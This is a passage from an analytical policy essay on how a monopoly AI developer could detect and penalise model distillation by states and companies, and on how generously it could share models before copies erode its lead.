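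The third addresses a weakness of competitive markets. A distiller can reach GPT-5.5 through OpenAI, Microsoft or Amazon, and each company sees only its own part of the traffic. Amazon promises customers of its Bedrock service that it won't share their inputs and outputs with the companies that made the models. AI companies do exchange some information, partly through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. But Toner has heard that the companies' lawyers advise them to limit these exchanges because they might break competition law.

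CNAS wants the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to issue guidance that removes this fear and clarifies what customer data companies may disclose under the Stored Communications Act. The Forum's members could then pool hashes of suspicious prompts, as technology companies already do with terrorist material. Matching hashes at two companies would suggest a coordinated campaign. CNAS would also include xAI, which is not a member, and services such as OpenRouter that pass requests to many models. It would have the NSA help identify the people behind anonymous accounts.

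For those who continue, CNAS proposes escalating sanctions under a presidential emergency order. The government would first freeze the assets of resellers involved in known campaigns and bar American companies from serving the Chinese developers. If the developers carried on, it would freeze their assets too.

CNAS supports this programme with a claim that somewhat overstates the figures it cites. It cites an estimate that the 16 million exchanges with Claude produced 150 to 400 billion tokens, and argues that even a third of that exceeds R1's fine-tuning data "by orders of magnitude". A third is 8 to 21 times the size of that data, or about one order of magnitude.

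A single developer would avoid much of the trouble over sharing information. If it ran every copy of its models itself, it would see all the traffic, and it would have no competitors whose lawyers might object. But many states would probably refuse to let a foreign body read their ministries' questions, and would prefer to send everything through a national gateway that removes names and locations. To the developer, such a gateway would look much like OpenRouter, with many users behind one address. The developer would still see the prompts but would lose most of the other signs of copying.

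A monopoly developer would also have no competitors to confirm its suspicions. Anthropic's accusations were somewhat more credible because other companies had seen the same activity. A monopoly developer that accused a state would be the supplier, the witness and the injured party, which is a good reason to let an independent auditor read the logs.

Toner and Sokhansanj both warn against going too far to prevent distillation. Toner thinks measures aimed only at distillation could do more harm than good if they restrict how companies offer their products or take staff away from detecting cyberattacks. A monopoly developer would face the same trade-off. When its monitors have limited time, it should probably put misuse first, because the copying of a model it considered safe enough to share is less urgent than an attack on a power grid.

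Sokhansanj makes the more basic objection that AI companies trained their models on what everyone else had written, and a new property right in outputs would let them stop others from learning in the same way. He would act against false accounts and leave outputs unrestricted. A monopoly would increase the unfairness he describes, because nobody could turn to another supplier. But his remedy would not protect the monopoly, since its recipients don't need false accounts. The least intrusive solution is a promise that binds only the states that sign the agreement and the users they are responsible for. Nobody would own the outputs, and a student in a non-member country who found an answer online would be free to use it.

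### Proof and penalties

Monitoring produces many false alarms when few users are distilling. Suppose 10,000 institutions use the models and 20 of them are distilling. A monitor that flags 80 per cent of distillers and 1 per cent of honest institutions will flag 16 distillers and about 100 honest institutions, so only about one alert in seven is correct. An alert alone therefore justifies questioning an institution but not penalising it.

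Now suppose inspectors can test a model from every flagged institution for a fingerprint. If the test catches 55 per cent of distilled models, as Xu and colleagues' did in its hardest trial, and wrongly flags 1 per cent of other models, about nine distillers and one honest institution remain. Nine in ten accusations would be right, but 11 of the 20 distillers would escape. The example uses invented numbers, and the two tests may not be independent, but it shows why an agreement should require stronger proof for more serious steps. An unusual pattern could be enough for a request for information. Temporary limits might need evidence that several accounts were working together. To protect honest states, the panel should require at least two independent kinds of evidence before a finding against a state, such as a fingerprint and matching training data, even though this would let some copiers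 go.

Penalties can also rise in steps. Anthropic may warn a customer, or slow, suspend or end its access. If OpenAI suspends a customer over a security emergency, it undertakes to keep the suspension as narrow as it reasonably can, and it gives customers 30 days to fix a serious breach before it ends the contract. With a state, the developer could begin by penalising only the institution responsible. Next it could withhold its newest model from the whole country for some months. This would suit the offence, because the offender couldn't train a student on a model it had never used, and hospitals would keep the service they already had.

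Complete exclusion is the least believable threat, because it would harm patients who had nothing to do with the breach and leave the excluded state with little to lose by building a rival. The possibility would still worry honest governments, since a country whose hospitals depend on the developer has to consider that a future majority of members might find a pretext to cut it off.

### A dispute from alert to penalty

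Suppose a member state has ten million people. Over six weeks, 400 accounts at its largest university send 900,000 requests for worked problems in medicine and programming. That is only about 54 a day per account, but the wording follows a few templates, many requests are for grading against criteria, and nearly all the accounts switch to a new model the day after its release. The developer slows the 400 accounts and asks the state for an explanation within 30 days. If the state had used a gateway that hid individual accounts, the developer would have seen only a small increase in the national total and would not have pursued the case.

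The state replies on the last day that the university is writing an examination bank for its medical schools, which is plausible and partly true. But the developer notices that a local company has just registered a tutoring model that is unusually good at programming, and asks for an inspection. The state objects that the company's training data contains patient records. The agreement has a rule for supervised access, so inspectors arrive on day 75. Without that rule, the argument could last a year.

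The inspectors begin with a fingerprint test on 10,000 passages. The model picks green tokens 51.6 per cent of the time, a result that chance would produce at most about once in 170 tests. The agreement requires a limit of 1 in 1,000. The inspectors can't just add passages to this test, because the state would rightly object that they had kept testing until they got the result they wanted. Instead, they announce a new test with 20,000 fresh passages and get the same share of green tokens. Chance would produce this result at most about once in 28,000 tests, which meets the agreement's requirement.

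The company answers that it trained on the university's examination bank, which anyone can read online. The fingerprint can't disprove this, but the neutral laboratory can by checking the training data. It finds matches for 600,000 of the 900,000 answers, and the university had published only 50,000 of them, so somebody gave the company the rest.

On day 150 the panel rules that the company distilled the developer's model without a licence. It finds no evidence that the government ordered this, but holds the state responsible for failing to investigate when the developer first complained. The company loses its access and must delete the model and the data. The state must wait six months for the developer's next model, but its hospitals keep the current one.

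Such a ruling could fail for political reasons if members had to confirm it by vote. Under Forethought's draft, for example, the United States alone would have enough votes to block a two-thirds majority, so an American ally might never face a penalty. It would be safer to let the panel's ruling take effect automatically unless a large majority voted to overturn it.

The company also benefits from slow enforcement. The ruling took five months, while fine-tuning a model with 32 billion weights on the 600,000 matched answers would take about 11 days on 16 H100 chips, at the speed of Muennighoff and colleagues' training run. Before the ruling, the company could have trained several student models and sold their services to half the country's schools. Inspectors can check that the registered model is no longer running in the company's data centre, but they can't check whether an employee kept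 the weights on a memory stick.

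## How generous sharing can be before it undermines the monopoly

Some copies will escape enforcement, as the one on the employee's memory stick might. Whether generous sharing would then defeat a monopoly depends on a short argument:

1. Broad access gives recipients enough outputs to train a model on.
2. At least one recipient will train one.
3. That model will be a near-equivalent of the developer's own.
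4. Nobody can recall the copy once it exists.
5. So broad sharing ends the developer's exclusivity.

Premise 1 is hard to deny, since DeepSeek's student models needed fewer examples than a small country's ordinary use would produce in a week. Premise 4 is nearly as hard to deny, since Clare and colleagues note that under some forms of access, it becomes practically impossible to restrict or recall capabilities that have spread widely.

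People who think a generous monopoly can last therefore tend to deny premise 2 or premise 3. They say that recipients who are treated well won't want to copy the models, or that a copy will always be out of date.

Premise 2 requires only one copier. Suppose 100 states have access and each has a 2 per cent chance of copying the developer's model in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one copies it that year is 1 − 0.98^100, or 87 per cent. If that state then publishes the weights, the other 99 can use the copy too.

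### How far behind a copy stays

The objection to premise 3 is that by the time a distilled copy is ready, the developer has a better model.

Open-weight models again provide the closest thing to a measurement of the copying lag. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared the release date of each major open-weight model with the date a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. At release, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 and Amazon's Ergo was 175. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026, was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December, because the lag grows each day until a better open-weight model is released.

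Open models lag further behind on tests that developers can't prepare for. *how far behind are open models* compares scores on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of 8 to 10 months on private ones and 4 to 6 months on public ones. The lag may also depend on access. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warns that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind under export controls and a crackdown on distillation, though it would be hard to tell how much each measure contributed.

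Six months is a reasonable round figure, but what it is worth depends on how much progress the developer makes in that time:

lead = copying lag × speed of progress

Here speed is a fraction of the developer's former speed. At full speed, a six-month lag leaves the copy six months of progress behind. If the developer slows to a quarter of that speed, the same lag is worth only 6 × ¼ = 1.5 months of former progress, or about six weeks. If the developer stops, the copy has a fixed target and the lead eventually disappears. (These figures are an illustration, and assume that the slowdown doesn't change the copying lag.)

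This is awkward for plans such as MAGIC and Intelsat for AGI, which propose a monopoly largely to slow AI development down. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) makes a similar point about the United States and China. It argues that the important question is how large the gap would be if the leader slowed down, and it singles out distillation as a source of Chinese capability that the US could act against.

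Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, offers a way to estimate that gap. In Gan's model of a leader and a follower, the follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning whatever it learns from the leader. Distillation is one form of diffusion. If all the speeds are constant, the gap G changes each month by

ν − a − δG

where ν is the leader's speed, a is the speed of the follower's own research, and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. Diffusion weakens as the gap shrinks, because there is less left to learn. In Gan's main example the follower starts six months behind, gets 81 per cent of its initial progress from diffusion, and needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. The 81 per cent is not a measurement. Gan derived it from a scenario that assumed the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up, and with a lag of eight months it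 would be roughly 58 per cent.

A recipient that obeyed the training ban would do almost no research of its own, so a would be close to zero. The table applies Gan's equation, with Gan's δ of 0.106, to such a recipient and to one that secretly does research at a fifth of the developer's former speed. It gives the developer's long-run lead in months of progress at that former speed.

| Developer's speed | Recipient only copies | Recipient also does research |
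|---|---|---|
| Full | 9.4 months | 7.5 months |
| A quarter | 2.4 months | About 2 weeks |
| Stopped | Halves every 6.5 months | Gone after about 15 months |

As the developer slows down, its lead over a recipient that only copies shrinks in proportion to its speed, as in the simple calculation, but its lead over one that also does research shrinks much faster. The ban on outside training therefore matters most for a developer that has slowed down, even though it does little to catch distillation. The equation leaves out the ageing of the recipient's base model, which should leave a copier that obeys the ban further behind.

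As stocks of chips grow, a pausing developer has less time to react. In Gan's full model, computing capacity doubles every six months, even during a pause. A follower that secretly resumes development would need 12 months to catch up if it did so at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it did so a year later and 5.7 months after two years. An inspectorate that takes ten months to find a secret project would be fast enough at first but too slow a year later. Gan calculates that after 18.9 months the monitoring needed to deter cheating would cost more than either side gained from the agreement, or after 31.8 months if monitoring cost half as much. These dates depend on assumed payoffs, but the trend is plausible, and a monopoly that intends to pause for years would need to limit recipients' chips as well as their training runs.

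Chips also give the developer an advantage that copying doesn't remove. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that America's real edge over China is having about nine times as much AI compute, rather than being a few months ahead in research. More compute allows a country to run more AI researchers, experiments and AI workers at once. A recipient with a perfect copy and a few hundred chips would be weak against a developer with millions, although a small number of chips may be enough for a cyberattack.

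### Whether generosity removes the motive

Premise 2 assumes that somebody will want to copy the models. Forethought argues that non-members should benefit so that they have something to lose, and this reasoning applies to distillation too. Clare and colleagues add that credible sharing makes losing a race less harmful, so a lagging state may do better by cutting its own AI investment and taking its share. But they also cite research suggesting that sharing technology can narrow the gap, which gives the lagging state a better chance of winning and a reason to enter a race it would otherwise have avoided.

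A simple model of the recipient's choice shows when each effect is likely to dominate:

gain from copying = V − C − p × L

V is the value of an independent copy to the recipient, C is the cost of making it, p is the chance of detection, and L is the value of the access the recipient would lose if caught. The recipient gains from copying if the result is positive. The numbers below are invented.

| Access | V | C | p | L | Gain from copying |
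|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 10 | 2 | 0.3 | 20 | +2 |
| Generous, copy worth the same | 10 | 2 | 0.3 | 30 | −1 |
| Generous, copy worth more | 14 | 2 | 0.3 | 30 | +3 |

Raising the value of access from 20 to 30 deters the recipient from copying, as Forethought would hope. But if the developer raises it by offering a better model, the recipient can also make a better copy. In the last row, the better model adds 4 to the value of copying but only 0.3 × 10 = 3 to the expected penalty, so copying is more attractive than it was under modest access.

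Generosity therefore deters copying only if the value of the extra access, multiplied by the chance of detection (p), exceeds the value of the improvement in the copy. Money, medicines and lower prices easily meet this condition because they give the recipient more to lose without improving its copy, but a better model may not, because it could improve the copy too. The developer could also raise the chance of detection through registration and inspection. In the last row, copying would no longer be worthwhile once p rose above 0.4.

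Recipients also have to believe that the benefits will last. If a government thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the developer will stop sharing anyway, access worth 30 is worth only 20 to it, and in the middle row copying is again the better choice. Governments have good reason for such doubts. Clare and colleagues note that in 2023 only five of 31 rich countries exceeded the United Nations foreign aid target of 0.7 per cent of national income. The deterrent is also weaker if the actual penalty for copying is only a delay in getting the next model.

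In *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?*, Sen, Wu and Ziani (2026) analyse a more detailed version of this choice for companies. A competitor buys outputs, trains a cheaper model on them and sells access to it. The more outputs it buys, the more likely the authorities are to detect it, in which case it pays a penalty and leaves the market. Sen and colleagues prove that some finite penalty always deters distillation completely. They assume that buying even a single token carries some chance of detection and that the competitor cares only about profit. A state that sees dependence on a foreign developer as a threat to its security may want a copy enough to accept any penalty the treaty's members would be willing to impose.

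Deterrence can also work and still leave a lot of successful copying. In Gan's example, a 32 per cent chance of timely detection is enough to make a secret advance no better than compliance. Anyone who tried anyway, because they miscalculated or because their government valued the advance more highly, would succeed about two times in three.

Cheap access probably weakens the commercial motive to copy, because a company that wants to undercut the developer has little to gain if the developer charges almost nothing. In one version of Sen and colleagues' economic model, when the price of outputs is already low, lowering it further leads the competitor to distil less. The developer can also distil its own model into a smaller, cheaper one. Sen and colleagues show that the developer can always choose a quality and price that take away all the competitor's customers, at least for a while, though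 this may lose money. A monopoly developer with a duty to share might accept the loss. It should offer the small model over an API where possible, to avoid handing out a new base model.

These measures work better on firms than on ministries. Low prices leave a government just as dependent on the developer as before.

### What exclusivity is supposed to protect

The argument concludes that exclusivity ends. A monopoly developer may want exclusivity to keep a lead in ability, to be able to stop development everywhere, or to control dangerous uses, and the same copy can destroy one of these advantages while leaving another almost intact.

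A developer can keep its lead in ability despite copying as long as it keeps improving its models. If it needs to be three months of progress ahead and copies trail by six, it can share its current models and still have a margin of three months. The lead shrinks when the developer slows down, so it should build a larger one beforehand, for instance by keeping its newest model to itself for some months before a planned pause.

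The power to stop development is more fragile. A copy is no more capable than a model that already exists, so it doesn't break a halt by itself, but its owner can try to build on it. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026) models fields that advance through many small refinements and occasional leaps. People with direct access to the best existing solution can improve it in small steps, while those without access find progress harder and depend more on rare leaps. A recipient with API access can't modify the best model, but once it has a good copy, it can try small changes to that copy.

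Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent American developers now base products on Chinese open models, despite the dispute over distillation. A copy can also help to train its successor. Under a plan like ControlAI's, with a 20-year halt, even slow improvement without the original teacher model would be a serious problem, because a copy that started three years behind would have plenty of time to catch up.

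Control over dangerous uses depends on whether a model can do a particular kind of harm, and a model some months behind the best may well be able to. Epoch AI tested GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, on security fixes for the Firefox browser that were already public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The lag of six to seven months behind the best models in cyber abilities was evidently too short to prevent this.

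The lag still has some defensive value, because a developer could spend those months using its own model to find and repair flaws before anyone can use a copy to exploit them. This works for software, which companies can update quickly, but would help much less against a new pathogen. For such dangers, the developer would do better to remove the dangerous ability from the model it shares, or to refuse requests on the subject. A student model can't train on answers the developer never gave, although general skill in biology might still give it some of that ability.

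### The case for giving up some exclusivity

Copying could also limit a monopoly developer's power, which many people would welcome. Clare and colleagues warn that powerful states could use shared benefits to pressure weaker ones, or withdraw the benefits after recipients had come to rely on them. A ban on developing competing models could make this worse by keeping recipients from building their own abilities. Clare and colleagues cite a precedent from climate policy, where many projects that transferred green technology under the Kyoto Protocol came with restrictive intellectual property clauses, and some recipient countries struggled to adapt the technology to local conditions.

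Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) are more pessimistic in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*. They expect AI benefit-sharing on its present course to reinforce the concentration of power, and compare it to global health, where poorer countries provide genetic material for research but often fail to receive the resulting products. They want poorer countries to bargain together and gain more control over the technology. India, for example, could use its large market as leverage.

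A country with its own copy would be harder to coerce, because its hospitals would have an older model to fall back on if the developer threatened to cut it off. On the economic side, Sen and colleagues find that competition from a distilled model can leave users better off, and that penalties strong enough to stop all distillation leave the original company free to charge monopoly prices.

But secret copying is a poor check on power because the wrong states would benefit most. A large middle-income country might have the base model, engineers and chips for a good copy, while the poorest countries would remain dependent. A government that oppresses its own people could copy as easily as one that fears foreign pressure. And each copy would weaken the developer's ability to pause AI development, which matters to everyone.

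Formal checks would be better. Forethought proposes dividing the project's data centres among the founding members and giving all their leaders access to kill switches, so that no single country could take control after AGI arrives. This would protect the founders from one another, but it wouldn't protect a non-member whose access depends on their votes.

A treaty could protect non-members by placing the weights of an older model with a neutral body. If the arbitration panel found that the developer had cut off a recipient without good cause, the body would release the weights to that recipient. This would give non-members much of the insurance that makes a secret copy attractive. If the arrangement lowered the value of a copy in the last row of the table from 14 to 10, copying would no longer be worthwhile. However, a thief might steal the weights, and nobody could take them back after a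 release. The developer should therefore deposit only models that it could tolerate in general circulation, and replace them from time to time so that the insurance keeps its value.

### Profits, products and models

Clare and colleagues' report compares ways of sharing AI's benefits, but it was not written for the case of a monopoly. The table adapts the report's options to that case and separates access to delayed models from access to current ones.

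| What the developer shares | Benefit delivered | Exclusivity lost |
|---|---|---|
| Profits | Cash for any purpose, but no technology | None directly, although a state could spend it on chips |
| Finished products | Medicines, materials and forecasts, on problems the developer chooses | Almost none |
| Delayed models | Help with the recipient's own problems, below the best standard | A copy trails by the delay plus the copying lag |
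| Current models | The best help available | A copy trails by the copying lag alone |

Some people would benefit more from other help than from access to the best model. Clare and colleagues estimate that a third of the world's people have no reliable internet connection. In early 2025, a month's moderate use of a leading model through an API cost about $18, which was 9 per cent of monthly economic output per person in India and 17 per cent in Ethiopia. Prices for a given level of ability have fallen since, but a family without electricity would still gain more from cash or a vaccine than from a chatbot.

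The size of the payments matters, however. Suppose Forethought's project pays out $1 trillion a year, and all 193 UN members share the 10 per cent set aside for countries in good standing, half of it equally and half by population. Iceland would receive about $670 per person and India about $6. The payments would therefore give small countries a lot to lose but matter little to large ones, which are much better able to make and use a copy. A formula weighted more towards population would be fairer and would probably deter more copying.

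The agreement could also give recipients a say in which finished products the developer makes. Clare and colleagues suggest a global fund for AI applications that address development problems. If recipients controlled such a fund, they could commission a malaria drug or a better flood forecast, and the developer would do the work without exposing its model.

Sharing delayed models is a compromise between sharing finished products and sharing current models. A copy's distance from the frontier, measured in months of progress at the developer's former pace, is the delay plus the copying lag, multiplied by the developer's current speed as a fraction of that pace. With a one-year delay and a six-month lag, a copy would be 18 months behind at full speed but only four and a half at quarter speed. To keep copies six months behind by the same measure at quarter speed, the developer would need an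 18-month delay, for a total of 24 months with the lag. Recipients would then be using a model only four and a half months of former progress out of date. If development halts completely, no fixed delay can preserve the lead permanently, because the newest model is eventually shared.

A long delay before sharing models would not work at first. Anyone can now download a model about three months behind the best closed one, so recipients would have little use for one that was a year old. A monopoly founded today would have to start by sharing fairly recent models, and could lengthen the delay only as the ban on outside training left the open-weight models further behind. In those early years recipients would have both outputs from recent models and good base models to train on them, so the risk of copying would be greatest when the developer most needed to persuade states to join.
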